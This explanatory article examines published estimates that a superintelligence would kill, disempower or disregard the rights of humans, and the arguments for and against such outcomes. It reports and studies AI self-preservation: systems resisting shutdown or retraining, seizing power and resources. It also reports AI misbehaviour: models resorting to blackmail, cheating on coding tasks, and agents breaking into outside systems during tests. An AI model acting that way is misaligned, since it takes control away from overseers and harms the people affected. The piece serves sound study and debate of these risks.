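# How likely a superintelligence would be to disregard human rights: how the estimates are made, tested and used

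## What the figures say and what kind of probability they are

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that would far exceed the best humans at almost all intellectual tasks. Researchers, company heads and commentators disagree about how such a system would treat people, and many state their view as a percentage. Some of the percentages are for ASI killing everyone, some are for ASI taking control from humanity, and some are for a wider class of outcomes in which large numbers of people lose life, liberty or control over their own affairs. Here, "disregard of human rights" means that wider class. Published figures run from under 1% to over 99%, and some people give a range as wide as 10% to 90%. No ASI has ever existed, so none of these figures comes from counting past cases.

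The informal name for such a figure is p(doom), short for "probability of doom". L'Express, relying on a 2023 New York Times article, traces its first use to a Boston programmer in 2009. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* describes the term as an inside joke that spread beyond its online circle in 2023, after researchers signed an open letter about the threat from AI.

One of these figures was widely reported in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day he was backed on X by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger wrote that people at the company "earnestly believe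 AI could kill all humans" and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." The BBC's Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning, about the figure. NDTV Profit (2026) reports that Hinton replied that "nobody knows how to estimate it" and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate".

Hinton's answer sounds like a contradiction. Whether it is one depends on what kind of probability he and Hubinger were talking about.

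### Credences and frequencies

In 1662 John Graunt, a London merchant, worked out from the city's parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born there died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute uses his tables as an example of a probability that other people can check, because anyone with the same records could redo the sums and the next year's deaths could prove him wrong. Graunt's 36% is a frequency, the share of cases in which something happened.

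Hubinger's 10% is a credence, or subjective probability, which is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something, given their evidence. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti soon afterwards, defined this idea precisely in terms of bets. A person's credence in rain tomorrow is 30% if they would be equally happy to buy or sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Someone who pays $60 for a ticket on rain and $60 for a ticket on dry weather spends $120 and collects only $100 whatever happens. Credences that rule out guaranteed losses like this are called coherent, and they obey the ordinary rules of probability.

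A bet that pays out on human extinction is worthless to its holder, so a credence in extinction has to be defined by a comparison instead. A person has a 10% credence in extinction if they are exactly as confident of it as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Ramsey's underlying idea was that beliefs show in what people are prepared to do, and some people do act on their beliefs about extinction. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. He said on a podcast that he has paid nothing into his retirement account for a decade, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*.

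On this reading, Hinton's two remarks are consistent. Nobody has a method for measuring the chance, but a confidence of about one in ten still seems reasonable to him. He had been blunter a month earlier, in August, when he told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*).

Coherence is a weak constraint, because one person can coherently assign 95% and another 5% to the same outcome. Cosmos Institute concludes that a number constrained only by coherence carries no information about the world. That seems too strong for credences in general, since a sensible person's credence in rain also changes with the barometer. But it is a fair warning against reading 10% as a frequency counted from records, like the figures in Graunt's mortality tables.

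### Why people give numbers

One argument for giving a number anyway is that verbal warnings commit the speaker to very little. Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, recalls Philip Tetlock's finding that many expert forecasters issued warnings too vague for anyone to hold them to account. A forecaster might say that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis without defining a crisis or giving a date. "Serious risk" has the same defect, because one listener takes it to mean 2% and another 40%, and the speaker can claim to have been right in either case. Words also hide disagreement. Two people can agree that extinction "cannot be ruled out" while one thinks it a hundred times more likely than the other does.

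Unlike verbal descriptions of risk, numbers can also be used in calculations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety although he was unsure how worried he should be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that the effort might still be worthwhile because, if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million (0.001 multiplied by a world population of a little over eight billion).

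Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a stated probability implies expertise. People who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has ever observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory, but people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. People do misread the number, but dropping it would not solve the problem, since they would give "serious risk" from the same man the same authority. It would probably help more to say what the number refers to. Hubinger's figure also covered a wide range, since "more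 than 10%" is true of both 11% and 90%.

### What a figure has to specify

A percentage of this kind means little unless the speaker specifies the event, the deadline, whether they are assuming that somebody builds ASI, and what they assume governments and companies will do about the danger. Within days, reports of Hubinger's post had left out or changed several of these details.

"Doom" can mean any of several events. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Hinton's estimate has been reported for two different events. In an interview that Fortune reported, he gave "10% to 20%" as the chance that AI systems "will take over", while Axios gives the same range for AI causing human extinction. He may well have said both on different occasions, but a takeover that leaves people alive would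 count only as the first. Even Hubinger's wording is ambiguous, because "could kill" may mean that AI will have the power to kill everyone or that it will do so. A 10% chance that AI will have that power is a milder claim than a 10% chance that it will use it. Most reporters took him to mean that AI will kill everyone, and it seems he did mean that.

Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator, probably gives the oddest estimates. Shapira, in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, reports that Narayanan puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" but gives a 5% chance that every human body will be discarded for a silicon substrate by then. Narayanan doesn't count that as doom, but anyone who does would have to record his estimate as 5% or more.

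Deadlines also get distorted when estimates are repeated. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which in September 2026 means by about September 2036. A summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* says "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes his words correctly but a few lines later restates them as "by 2030". If the danger were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would be slightly more than 1% a year, and the risk up to the end of 2030 would be between 4% and 5%. It would be lower still for someone who expects ASI to arrive only in the 2030s.

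Whether the figure assumes ASI matters more than anything else on the list except perhaps the event. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true, written P(A | B) and read "the probability of A given B". If the event is that an ASI kills everyone, then

P(an ASI kills everyone) = P(somebody builds ASI) × P(it kills everyone | somebody builds it).

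Hubinger's figure is unconditional, so it already includes his doubts about whether ASI will arrive within the decade. In a follow-up post, which HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) reproduces in English, he said that he thought the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence. Someone who shared his 10% and gave ASI an even chance of arriving within the decade would have to put the chance of extinction given ASI at 20%. By contrast, Soares and his co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky put the condition into the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When the podcast's host asked Soares for an unconditional figure, he answered "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to Gioino. Since he expects ASI to cause the extinction, he must also think it more likely than not that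 somebody will build ASI within ten years.

An unconditional figure also depends on policy, because it averages over everything people might do in response. Suppose a person gives governments a one-in-three chance of agreeing on an enforceable slowdown, and puts the risk at 4% with such an agreement and 13% without one. Their overall figure is ⅓ × 4% + ⅔ × 13% = 10%, and it would fall if a treaty became more likely, even with no new facts about AI. Soares told the podcast that he does not think the end is inevitable and does everything he can to stop it, so his "more than 50%" presumably includes a forecast that such efforts will fall short. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises Hubinger's figure as the chance "without proper safeguards", but Hubinger's post contained no such condition. With that condition, the 10% would apply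 only if those safeguards were missing, and his overall figure would presumably be lower.

Reports can also attribute an estimate to the wrong person. L'Express attributed the 10% to Coxon, whose own post gave no percentage, while Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* noted that Hubinger had stated a personal view and that Anthropic had assigned no official probability.

### The ladder of events

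People use "doom" for events that range from narrow to broad. The narrowest is an ASI killing every human being. A broader one is an ASI disempowering humanity, so that humanity permanently loses control over its future whether or not people die. The broadest is disregard of human rights, as defined at the start.

Each rung contains the one below it. If an ASI kills everybody, humanity has certainly lost control over its future, so every case of extinction is also a case of disempowerment. The probability of the wider event is therefore the probability of the narrower one plus something that cannot be negative:

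P(disempowerment) = P(extinction) + P(disempowerment with survivors) ≥ P(extinction).

The step up to disregard of human rights works in the same way, but it raises a question of definition. An ASI might rule kindly and let people run their daily lives. Whether this counts as disregard depends on whether "control over their own affairs" includes the affairs people settle together, such as who governs them and by what laws. Taking part in government is an ordinary human right, so it seems reasonable to include these shared affairs, in which case the nesting holds.

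A person who rates extinction as more likely than disempowerment, which includes extinction, is incoherent in the betting sense, because a trader can make them lose money whatever happens. If they would buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 on extinction for $10, and one that pays $100 on disempowerment for $5, a trader can sell them the first and buy the second from them, which leaves them $5 down. If extinction comes, the two payouts cancel, and if neither outcome happens, neither ticket pays, so they lose $5 in both cases. If humanity loses control but survives, they owe another $100.

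All this holds only if every rung has the same cause, deadline and assumptions. A 10% chance of extinction by 2100 is compatible with a 3% chance of disempowerment by 2030 because the deadlines differ. Many people's p(doom) includes extinction through a virus that terrorists designed with the help of a weaker AI, which is not on this ladder because its cause is different.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, gives examples of how an ASI could violate people's rights while leaving them alive. An ASI with a weak preference for keeping humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere through its industrial growth, and house the survivors in a shelter. It might scan people's brains and run them as software without asking. It might rewire everyone's brain so that they warmly approved of it. The definition also covers less exotic cases, such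 as an ASI that decided where people could live, read all their messages, annulled their elections, or controlled the food supply and fed only those who complied.

One further case belongs only on the top rung. An ASI might obey a small group of rulers and imprison or kill large numbers of other people on their orders. The people imprisoned would lose their liberty, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control of its future, because some humans would still be in charge. A p(doom) for AI takeover would therefore leave this case out.

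### Christiano's figures, rung by rung

In 2023 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, published what is still the clearest example of one person's estimates for several outcomes. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, meaning a world governed by AI systems that do not share human values or care much about helping people. This included 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for a later takeover by still smarter systems built by AI. He put the probability that most humans die within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20%, with 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive war. He put the probability that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within those ten years at 46%. That total combines the 22%, the 9%, and another 15% for mistakes such as a permanent dystopia or unwise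 commitments.

Dividing 11% by 22% gives a 50% chance, on his estimates, that most people die if AI takes over. The other half of his takeover probability covers worlds where most people survive under AI rule, which a question only about deaths would have missed. The 46% is too broad to be his figure for disregard of human rights by AI, because it includes wars and mistakes that humans might cause without AI. The figures imply only that his credence in such disregard should have been at least 22%. The time frames in his sum also don't match, since the full 7% for a takeover "some day further down the line" is included in a total with a ten-year limit.

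Christiano would probably not have minded the looseness, since he asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure and said that he might put the same belief at 33% one day and 66% another. He told them not to defer even to the 15%, the only figure that had much to do with his job. He joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, and in a statement from that week quoted by Axios, he gave a condition instead of a percentage: "If we build superintelligence without more robust alignment", he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

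Greenblatt's notes, written during the debate over Yudkowsky and Soares's book, focus on the step from takeover to death. He guesses that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, extinction is about 25% likely and about 50% of the people then alive die in expectation. AIs with all the power and no motive to spare people would kill them, most likely as a by-product of industrial expansion. But sparing them would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. Greenblatt thinks it perhaps 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to spare people, and about 80% likely that such a small motive would be enough. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 70% that people survive the expansion.

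After some adjustments, he gives expansion a 15% chance of killing everyone. He adds 4% for AIs that actively want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, and 5% for deaths in the takeover itself, for a total of about 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects around 35% of people to die, so the overall expected share of people killed is about half (25% + 0.75 × 35%).

Christiano and Greenblatt both give a figure of 50%, but Christiano's is the probability that most people die, given a takeover, and Greenblatt's is the average share of people who die. Redwood Research also defines death more broadly than usual, including brain-rewiring and forced uploading that the victim would consider as bad as dying. Uploads that people consent to do not count, so the death toll depends partly on consent, which is a matter of rights.

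The result depends heavily on the probability that AIs would care even a little. Greenblatt puts it at 85%. One commenter on the notes found the reasoning sensible but could not go above 10% to 15%. Using the commenter's figure lowers the chance of surviving the expansion from about 70% to about 10%.

The same view of the future can produce different figures, depending on which outcome is being estimated. A reader who accepted Christiano's 22% for takeover and Greenblatt's 25% for extinction given takeover, and ignored the differences in definition, would put extinction through takeover at 0.22 × 0.25, or about 5.5%. The same reader would put disregard of human rights somewhere above 22%.

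### How one person can say both 10% and 50%

The condition and the ladder together can pull one person's figures even further apart. Take an invented forecaster with round numbers. She gives a 40% chance that somebody builds ASI within ten years. If that happens, she thinks there is a 50% chance that the ASI soon disregards human rights on a large scale, and a 25% chance that it kills everyone (the 25% lies inside the 50%). Then:

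- P(an ASI kills everyone within ten years) = 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%
- P(an ASI disregards human rights within ten years) = 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%
- P(an ASI kills everyone | somebody builds it) = 25%
- P(an ASI disregards human rights | somebody builds it) = 50%

A forecaster may truthfully tell a journalist that there is a 10% chance AI will kill everyone in the next decade, and tell a legislator that there is a 50% chance a superintelligence would disregard human rights. If the legislator adds "assuming that we pass no new laws", the forecaster might raise her 40% to 60%, and her first two answers would go up to 15% and 30%.

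Two people can also give the same figure, such as 10%, while disagreeing about how likely ASI is to arrive and how dangerous it would be, which is harder to notice. Suppose one thinks ASI has a 20% chance of arriving this decade and a 50% chance of killing everyone if it does. The other is certain it will arrive this decade and gives it a 10% chance of killing everyone. The first has a much stronger reason to oppose building it.

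### What individuals have said in public

Lists of p(doom) values usually give one number for each person and leave out the person's own words and what the number specifically refers to. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs AMI Labs, tends to be listed at under 1%, but his recent statements contain no percentage. Scribner reports him as saying that any guess is a wild one but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Forlini (2026) quotes only the words "zero concerns" in her headline, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. The comparison with nuclear war sets an upper limit only if we know what probability LeCun gives to nuclear war.

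Hinton has given several figures because he has answered several questions. Besides the 10% for extinction and the 10% to 20% for takeover, Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* records his estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, which he also called a gut feeling. The three figures are at least consistent, since the narrowest event, extinction, has the lowest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could refer to almost any of these events. The table leaves out Elon Musk's figure of around 20% and the 99.99% given by the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, because Scribner reports both without an event or a date. These individual estimates vary far more than survey averages do.

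| Speaker | Figure | Event | Deadline | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun (reported 2026) | No percentage: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", undefined | None | None | Scribner |
| Narayanan (2026) | "Literally zero" | All humans dying; excludes a move to silicon bodies | 2050 | None | Shapira |
| Hubinger (September 2026) | ">10%" | AI killing all humans | Ten years | None | CBS News |
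| Hinton (September 2026) | 10%, "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI killing all humans | Ten years | None | NDTV Profit |
| Hinton (earlier interview) | "10% to 20%" | AI taking over | None | None | Fortune |
| Amodei (2025) | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" | None | None | Axios |
| Soares (October 2026) | "More than 50%" | Humanity not lasting the decade | Ten years | None | Gioino |
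| Christiano (September 2026) | No percentage: "I expect" | Permanent loss of control | None | Superintelligence without more robust alignment | Axios |
| Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) | No percentage: "everyone dies" | Extinction | None | Somebody builds superintelligence with today's methods | Gioino |

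## Reasons a superintelligence might or might not respect human rights

Much of the disagreement between LeCun and Yudkowsky is about how an ASI would behave if somebody built one. Part of that dispute predates computers, since philosophers have long disagreed about whether a being that reasons well enough must also come to behave morally. If it must, people have less to fear from a machine that reasons better than they do.

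### Whether intelligence brings morality

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that no one can work out what to want by reason alone. *What might superintelligences value?* (Oxford University Press, 2015) explains that his followers sharply distinguish beliefs, which are meant to fit the world, from desires. On this view, greater intelligence gives a being truer beliefs and better ways to get what it wants, but need not change what it wants.

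Immanuel Kant thought that reason itself imposes moral rules, above all the categorical imperative. *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights* (Livingston and Risse, 2019) describes this imperative as a generalisation test. Stealing fails the test because there would be no property if everybody stole, and lying fails because there would be no communication if everybody lied. If Kant was right, a superintelligence could work out by reasoning alone that it must not enslave people.

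Even a moral ASI might doubt *human* rights, though. These rights start from the idea that human life is inviolable, which, as the philosopher Mathias Risse points out in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, tacitly ranks humans above other forms of life. He raises the prospect of machines that are sentient, smarter than people and perhaps eventually morally superior to them. Such a machine could reasonably ask why its interests should come second. Kant's ethics gives people some protection, since it covers all rational beings, and humans would still be rational.

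Nick Bostrom gave Hume's side of the dispute its modern form in 2012 with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goals. The usual example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible, becomes superintelligent, and turns the world and everyone in it into paperclips. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that a superintelligence would, by definition, outdo humans in almost every domain, including ethics. They argued that it should therefore recognize that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong, and choose a better goal.

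The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that an AI whose goal is to make paperclips could reflect on that goal. But it would judge any alternative, such as preserving ecosystems, by how many paperclips would result, so it would nearly always keep the goal it has. Häggström describes an exception in which a stronger AI that cares about ecosystems threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI adopts its goal, and promises 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The first AI agrees because switching goals would lead to more paperclips.

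Häggström then sets out what would have to be true for reason to make an ASI safe, and calls it the Moral Realism Tall Order. An objectively true morality must exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is (which he calls moral cognitivism), and knowing it must compel the agent to act on it (moral internalism). Philosophers dispute all three. Someone who gives each a 50% chance, supposing the earlier ones hold, gives the Tall Order a 12.5% chance. If they put the risk from an ASI at 50% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true, their overall estimate is 0.875 × 50%, or about 44%.

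Even a superintelligence that followed the true morality would probably pose some risk to human rights, because that morality might not include them. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it would convert all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. A milder version might imprison innocent people whenever doing so increased total pleasure. A superintelligence that arrived at Kant's ethics would be much better for human rights.

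Häggström admits that his defence of orthogonality is somewhat circular, since he assumes that an AI's final goals can stay fixed, which is part of what the Tall Order denies. He remains sceptical of the Tall Order, and puts the risk of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at around 10%. *The Problem*, an essay from Soares's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. The gap is partly due to the different conditions, but it also shows how little the orthogonality thesis settles. If the thesis is true, a murderous ASI is possible, but how probable one is depends on which goals people would actually end up giving it.

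The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a similar distinction. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay for a contest on AI risk, quotes him as accepting that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser could exist, just as some brilliant people care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it usually takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. He believes that education tends to improve people morally, so he expects something similar of a machine that has learned from human writing. The essay suggests testing this intuition by asking whether an AI trained on the internet, where people adore cats, would sacrifice countless cats for a negligible gain.

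The same essay points out a drawback of resemblance to humans, which is that a more human mind might want to torture people, while a paperclip maximiser has no interest in doing so. The essay compares a random mind, which has a 99% chance of wiping people out and a 1% chance of helping them flourish, with a mind trained on human material, which has a 90% chance of supporting human survival, a 9% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of making people suffer. Its author isn't sure which is preferable. Most people would surely choose the second, but the comparison matters more for human rights than for survival, because humans have committed every human rights violation so far.

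### The case for near certainty

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers using today's methods cannot choose the goals a superintelligence ends up with, and that almost any goal would give it reason to take resources and control. MIRI's essay sets out much the same argument step by step. Rob Bensinger mainly wrote the essay, which is separate from Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and they reviewed it.

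The argument that an ASI would disregard human rights begins with why it would have goals. A system that can complete a project lasting months has to notice obstacles and find ways around them. MIRI compares such a system to Stockfish, the leading chess program, which captures pieces because that helps it win, without disliking its opponent. Aaronson has suggested that powerful AI might instead remain a tool, no more able to plot against people than Windows 11. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* replies that systems which act for themselves would outcompete tools. Companies now sell AI agents, so this reply has held up better than Aaronson's suggestion.

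Developers train a neural network by adjusting a vast collection of numbers until its output scores well. They do not write its goals directly, and many different goals could produce the same scores. MIRI compares this to natural selection, which in effect trained humans only to pass on their genes. Humans ended up with a taste for sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until they became clever enough to invent junk food. MIRI expects an AI to acquire similar stand-ins for whatever its developers rewarded, and these to diverge from the developers' intentions as the system becomes more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares write in the book that a mature AI's preferences would be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

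The last step in the argument is that an AI with strange goals would have reason to take control. People could stop it from pursuing its goal by switching it off or changing the goal, and they might build a second ASI with a rival goal. They also use a good deal of energy and raw materials, which help with nearly any project. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* reports that LeCun told its author AI assistants won't want to take over unless people build the drive into them. On MIRI's account, no special drive is necessary, because control is useful for whatever the system is trying to do.

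This part of the argument supports disempowerment more directly than death, since an ASI could stop people from switching it off and take control of the electricity supply without killing anybody. MIRI expects an ASI to go further. Like Greenblatt, it thinks industrial expansion could kill people as a by-product, and it suggests the heat and waste could make the Earth uninhabitable within months. An ASI might also remove people to be rid of a competitor. MIRI imagines an ASI as equivalent to at least a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than humans, or about two hundred years of thought every week. It concedes that experiments would slow them down.

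In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares add that most possible minds would see no value in letting others live in their own way. This claim depends on how one counts possible minds. An ASI with such a mind would not value human rights even as an ideal.

### Whether developers get what they train for

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) give the most detailed reply to the comparison with evolution. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and critics have told them that their work will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral, but their argument is a serious one. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little of the information in a brain and nothing that a person learns during life. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly making small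 changes to all of its numbers to reduce error. Barnett and colleagues think this makes it more like a person's learning than like evolution. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

MIRI agrees that gradient descent is less random than natural selection, but argues that both find simple solutions first and build on them. The difference Barnett and colleagues point to still seems real, and it considerably weakens the junk-food analogy. Their own example is also limited, because upbringing is a good guide to people's opinions about moneylending but a worse guide to what they do once they have power that nobody can take away, which is the kind of power that worries MIRI.

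The two sides also interpret the same AI misbehaviour differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list six cases as signs of "alien drives", including a model that resorted to blackmail, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are rare and distinctly human failings. They add that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar. They are probably right that blackmail is more human than alien, but someone who worries about human rights has good reason not to accept a superintelligent human either, at least not one whom nobody could remove from power.

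Barnett and colleagues also argue that developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by releasing versions, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without a grand theory of alignment. A company has a commercial motive to keep making its models more controllable, because few customers will pay for a system that ignores instructions.

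Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the method stops working when it matters. Developers can correct their mistakes only until an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity, so whatever they have learned by then has to work the first time. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp line. They observe that Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to shut down easily, yet is nowhere near able to take over the world. They argue that AIs will pass through the same intermediate stage, when people can watch them and change course.

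Who is right depends partly on how long the middle period of powerful but beatable systems lasts, and partly on whether the important faults show up during it. If a system behaves well only because it is too weak to win, its developers see nothing to fix. But MIRI itself expects the first AIs that try to deceive their testers to be bad at it, so developers should catch some of them. Someone who expects the middle period to last several years should therefore give a lower probability that a superintelligence would disregard human rights than someone who expects a sudden jump to superintelligence.

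The profit motive is a weaker safeguard for human rights than it appears. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio cites fossil fuels and the drug thalidomide as cases in which profit and public safety diverged. Customers also want a product that obeys them, and although better control makes an AI takeover less likely, it doesn't protect people from rulers who give an obedient superintelligence cruel orders.

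### Law, trade and rival AIs

People respect one another's rights partly because courts, trading partners and rivals can penalize them if they don't. An ASI with indifferent or even hostile goals might respect human rights for the same reason. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein develop this idea furthest, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They expect human-level AIs to have goals that people don't share, and they expect today's law to push the two sides into conflict.

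Their reason is that the law treats an AI as its owner's property. The company that owns a somewhat misaligned AI will want to shut it down or retrain it, the AI has reason to resist, and each side does better by striking first, which makes the conflict a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose, for illustration, that each side scores 3 if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack, and that if only one attacks, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Whatever the other side does, attacking scores higher (4 against 3, or 1 against 0), so both attack and get 1 when they could have had 3.

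Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People could then trade with an AI for decades, for example by selling it computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer. If trade raises the value of peace from 3 to 10, an AI that expects people to stay peaceful scores 10 by doing the same and 4 by attacking. An AI that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so peace requires some trust. With these scores, peace is the better choice for either side if it thinks the other has at least a one-in-seven chance of staying peaceful. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would also help to create that trust, because it would show that people meant to cooperate.

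They argue that a right not to be shut down would achieve much less on its own, because people could not credibly promise to keep honouring it and because it benefits one side only at the other's expense. They also advise against giving AIs rights to privacy, self-improvement or unlimited copying, any of which could upset the balance. But owning property would at least give an AI something to lose, whereas fines would not deter a system that expects its owners to switch it off anyway.

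All this depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people might, even to an AI that does everything better, because of comparative advantage. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, since half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save the chips for work it values more. But if it is short of energy, people are a burden, because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein say that such an AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

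MIRI replies that people did not go on trading with horses after the car was invented, and turned the surplus ones into glue. An ASI could likewise build more machines instead of hiring people. Bengio argues more generally that bargains hold only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other. Salib and Goldstein think the outcome depends instead on whether victory is worth more to the AI than continued trade. It may well not be for a human-level AI, which is their main subject. But an ASI that could win easily and replace human workers with better machines would give up very little by attacking.

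Trade might also keep people alive without securing their rights. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies and non-citizens can enforce contracts in American courts while lacking some or all political rights, and suggest that AIs may therefore not need the vote. But if AIs came to power, people could be in the same position, with wages and property but no say in who governs them. That would be disregard of human rights under the definition used here.

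*Against Coercion* (2026) counts rival AIs as another check, arguing that an ASI would keep a contract with humans partly because the contract would protect it from other AIs. Anders Sandberg, quoted in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, also finds some hope in a world where many agents have comparable power and a shared interest in not being wiped out. But AIs could make such a pact with one another and leave humans out. The essay also warns that a war between ASIs could leave the Earth uninhabitable for people.

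*Against Coercion* would give an AI inalienable ownership of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing power it runs on. That seems hard to combine with an off-switch. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights often conflict and courts balance them, so a legal system could also balance an AI's rights against people's safety. This would work as long as the AI accepted the court's ruling. Bengio doubts that it would need to break the law openly. Corporate lawyers already find loopholes that legislators then have to close, and a superintelligence would be better at finding them than any legal team. He is not sure that people would get many chances to close them.

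Law and trade therefore probably reduce the risk most while AIs are strong but could still lose a fight with people. They reduce it much less once an ASI has nothing to fear from people and little to buy from them.

### How far present models should move the number

Evidence from existing systems could in principle narrow these disagreements. The usual measure of how much a piece of evidence should change a probability is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that an ASI would disregard human rights if somebody built one. The calculation is easiest with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

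new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Someone who starts with a 10% probability that a superintelligence would disregard human rights has odds of 1 to 9. Evidence that is twice as likely if it would disregard them as if it would not changes the odds to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 18%. For someone who starts at 90%, the same evidence changes the odds from 9 to 1 to 18 to 1, or 95%. The table gives the new probability for some other starting probabilities and likelihood ratios.

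| Starting probability | Ratio of ½ | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 82% | 95% | 99% |

Seven independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise an estimate from 10% to 93%. But seven incidents with the same underlying cause are not independent, and together they might count for little more than one.

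In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests, without authorisation. Someone who shares MIRI's view would see systems treating rules and other people's property as obstacles, as MIRI expects of goal-directed AI. They might judge the incidents three times as likely if an ASI would disregard human rights as if it would respect them, a likelihood ratio of 3. Someone who shares Barnett and colleagues' view would see faults that are normal in a new technology and get fixed. They would expect such faults whether or not an ASI would eventually respect rights, and might give a ratio of 1.2. If the first person started at 90% and the second at 10%, they would now be at 96% and 12%, slightly further apart.

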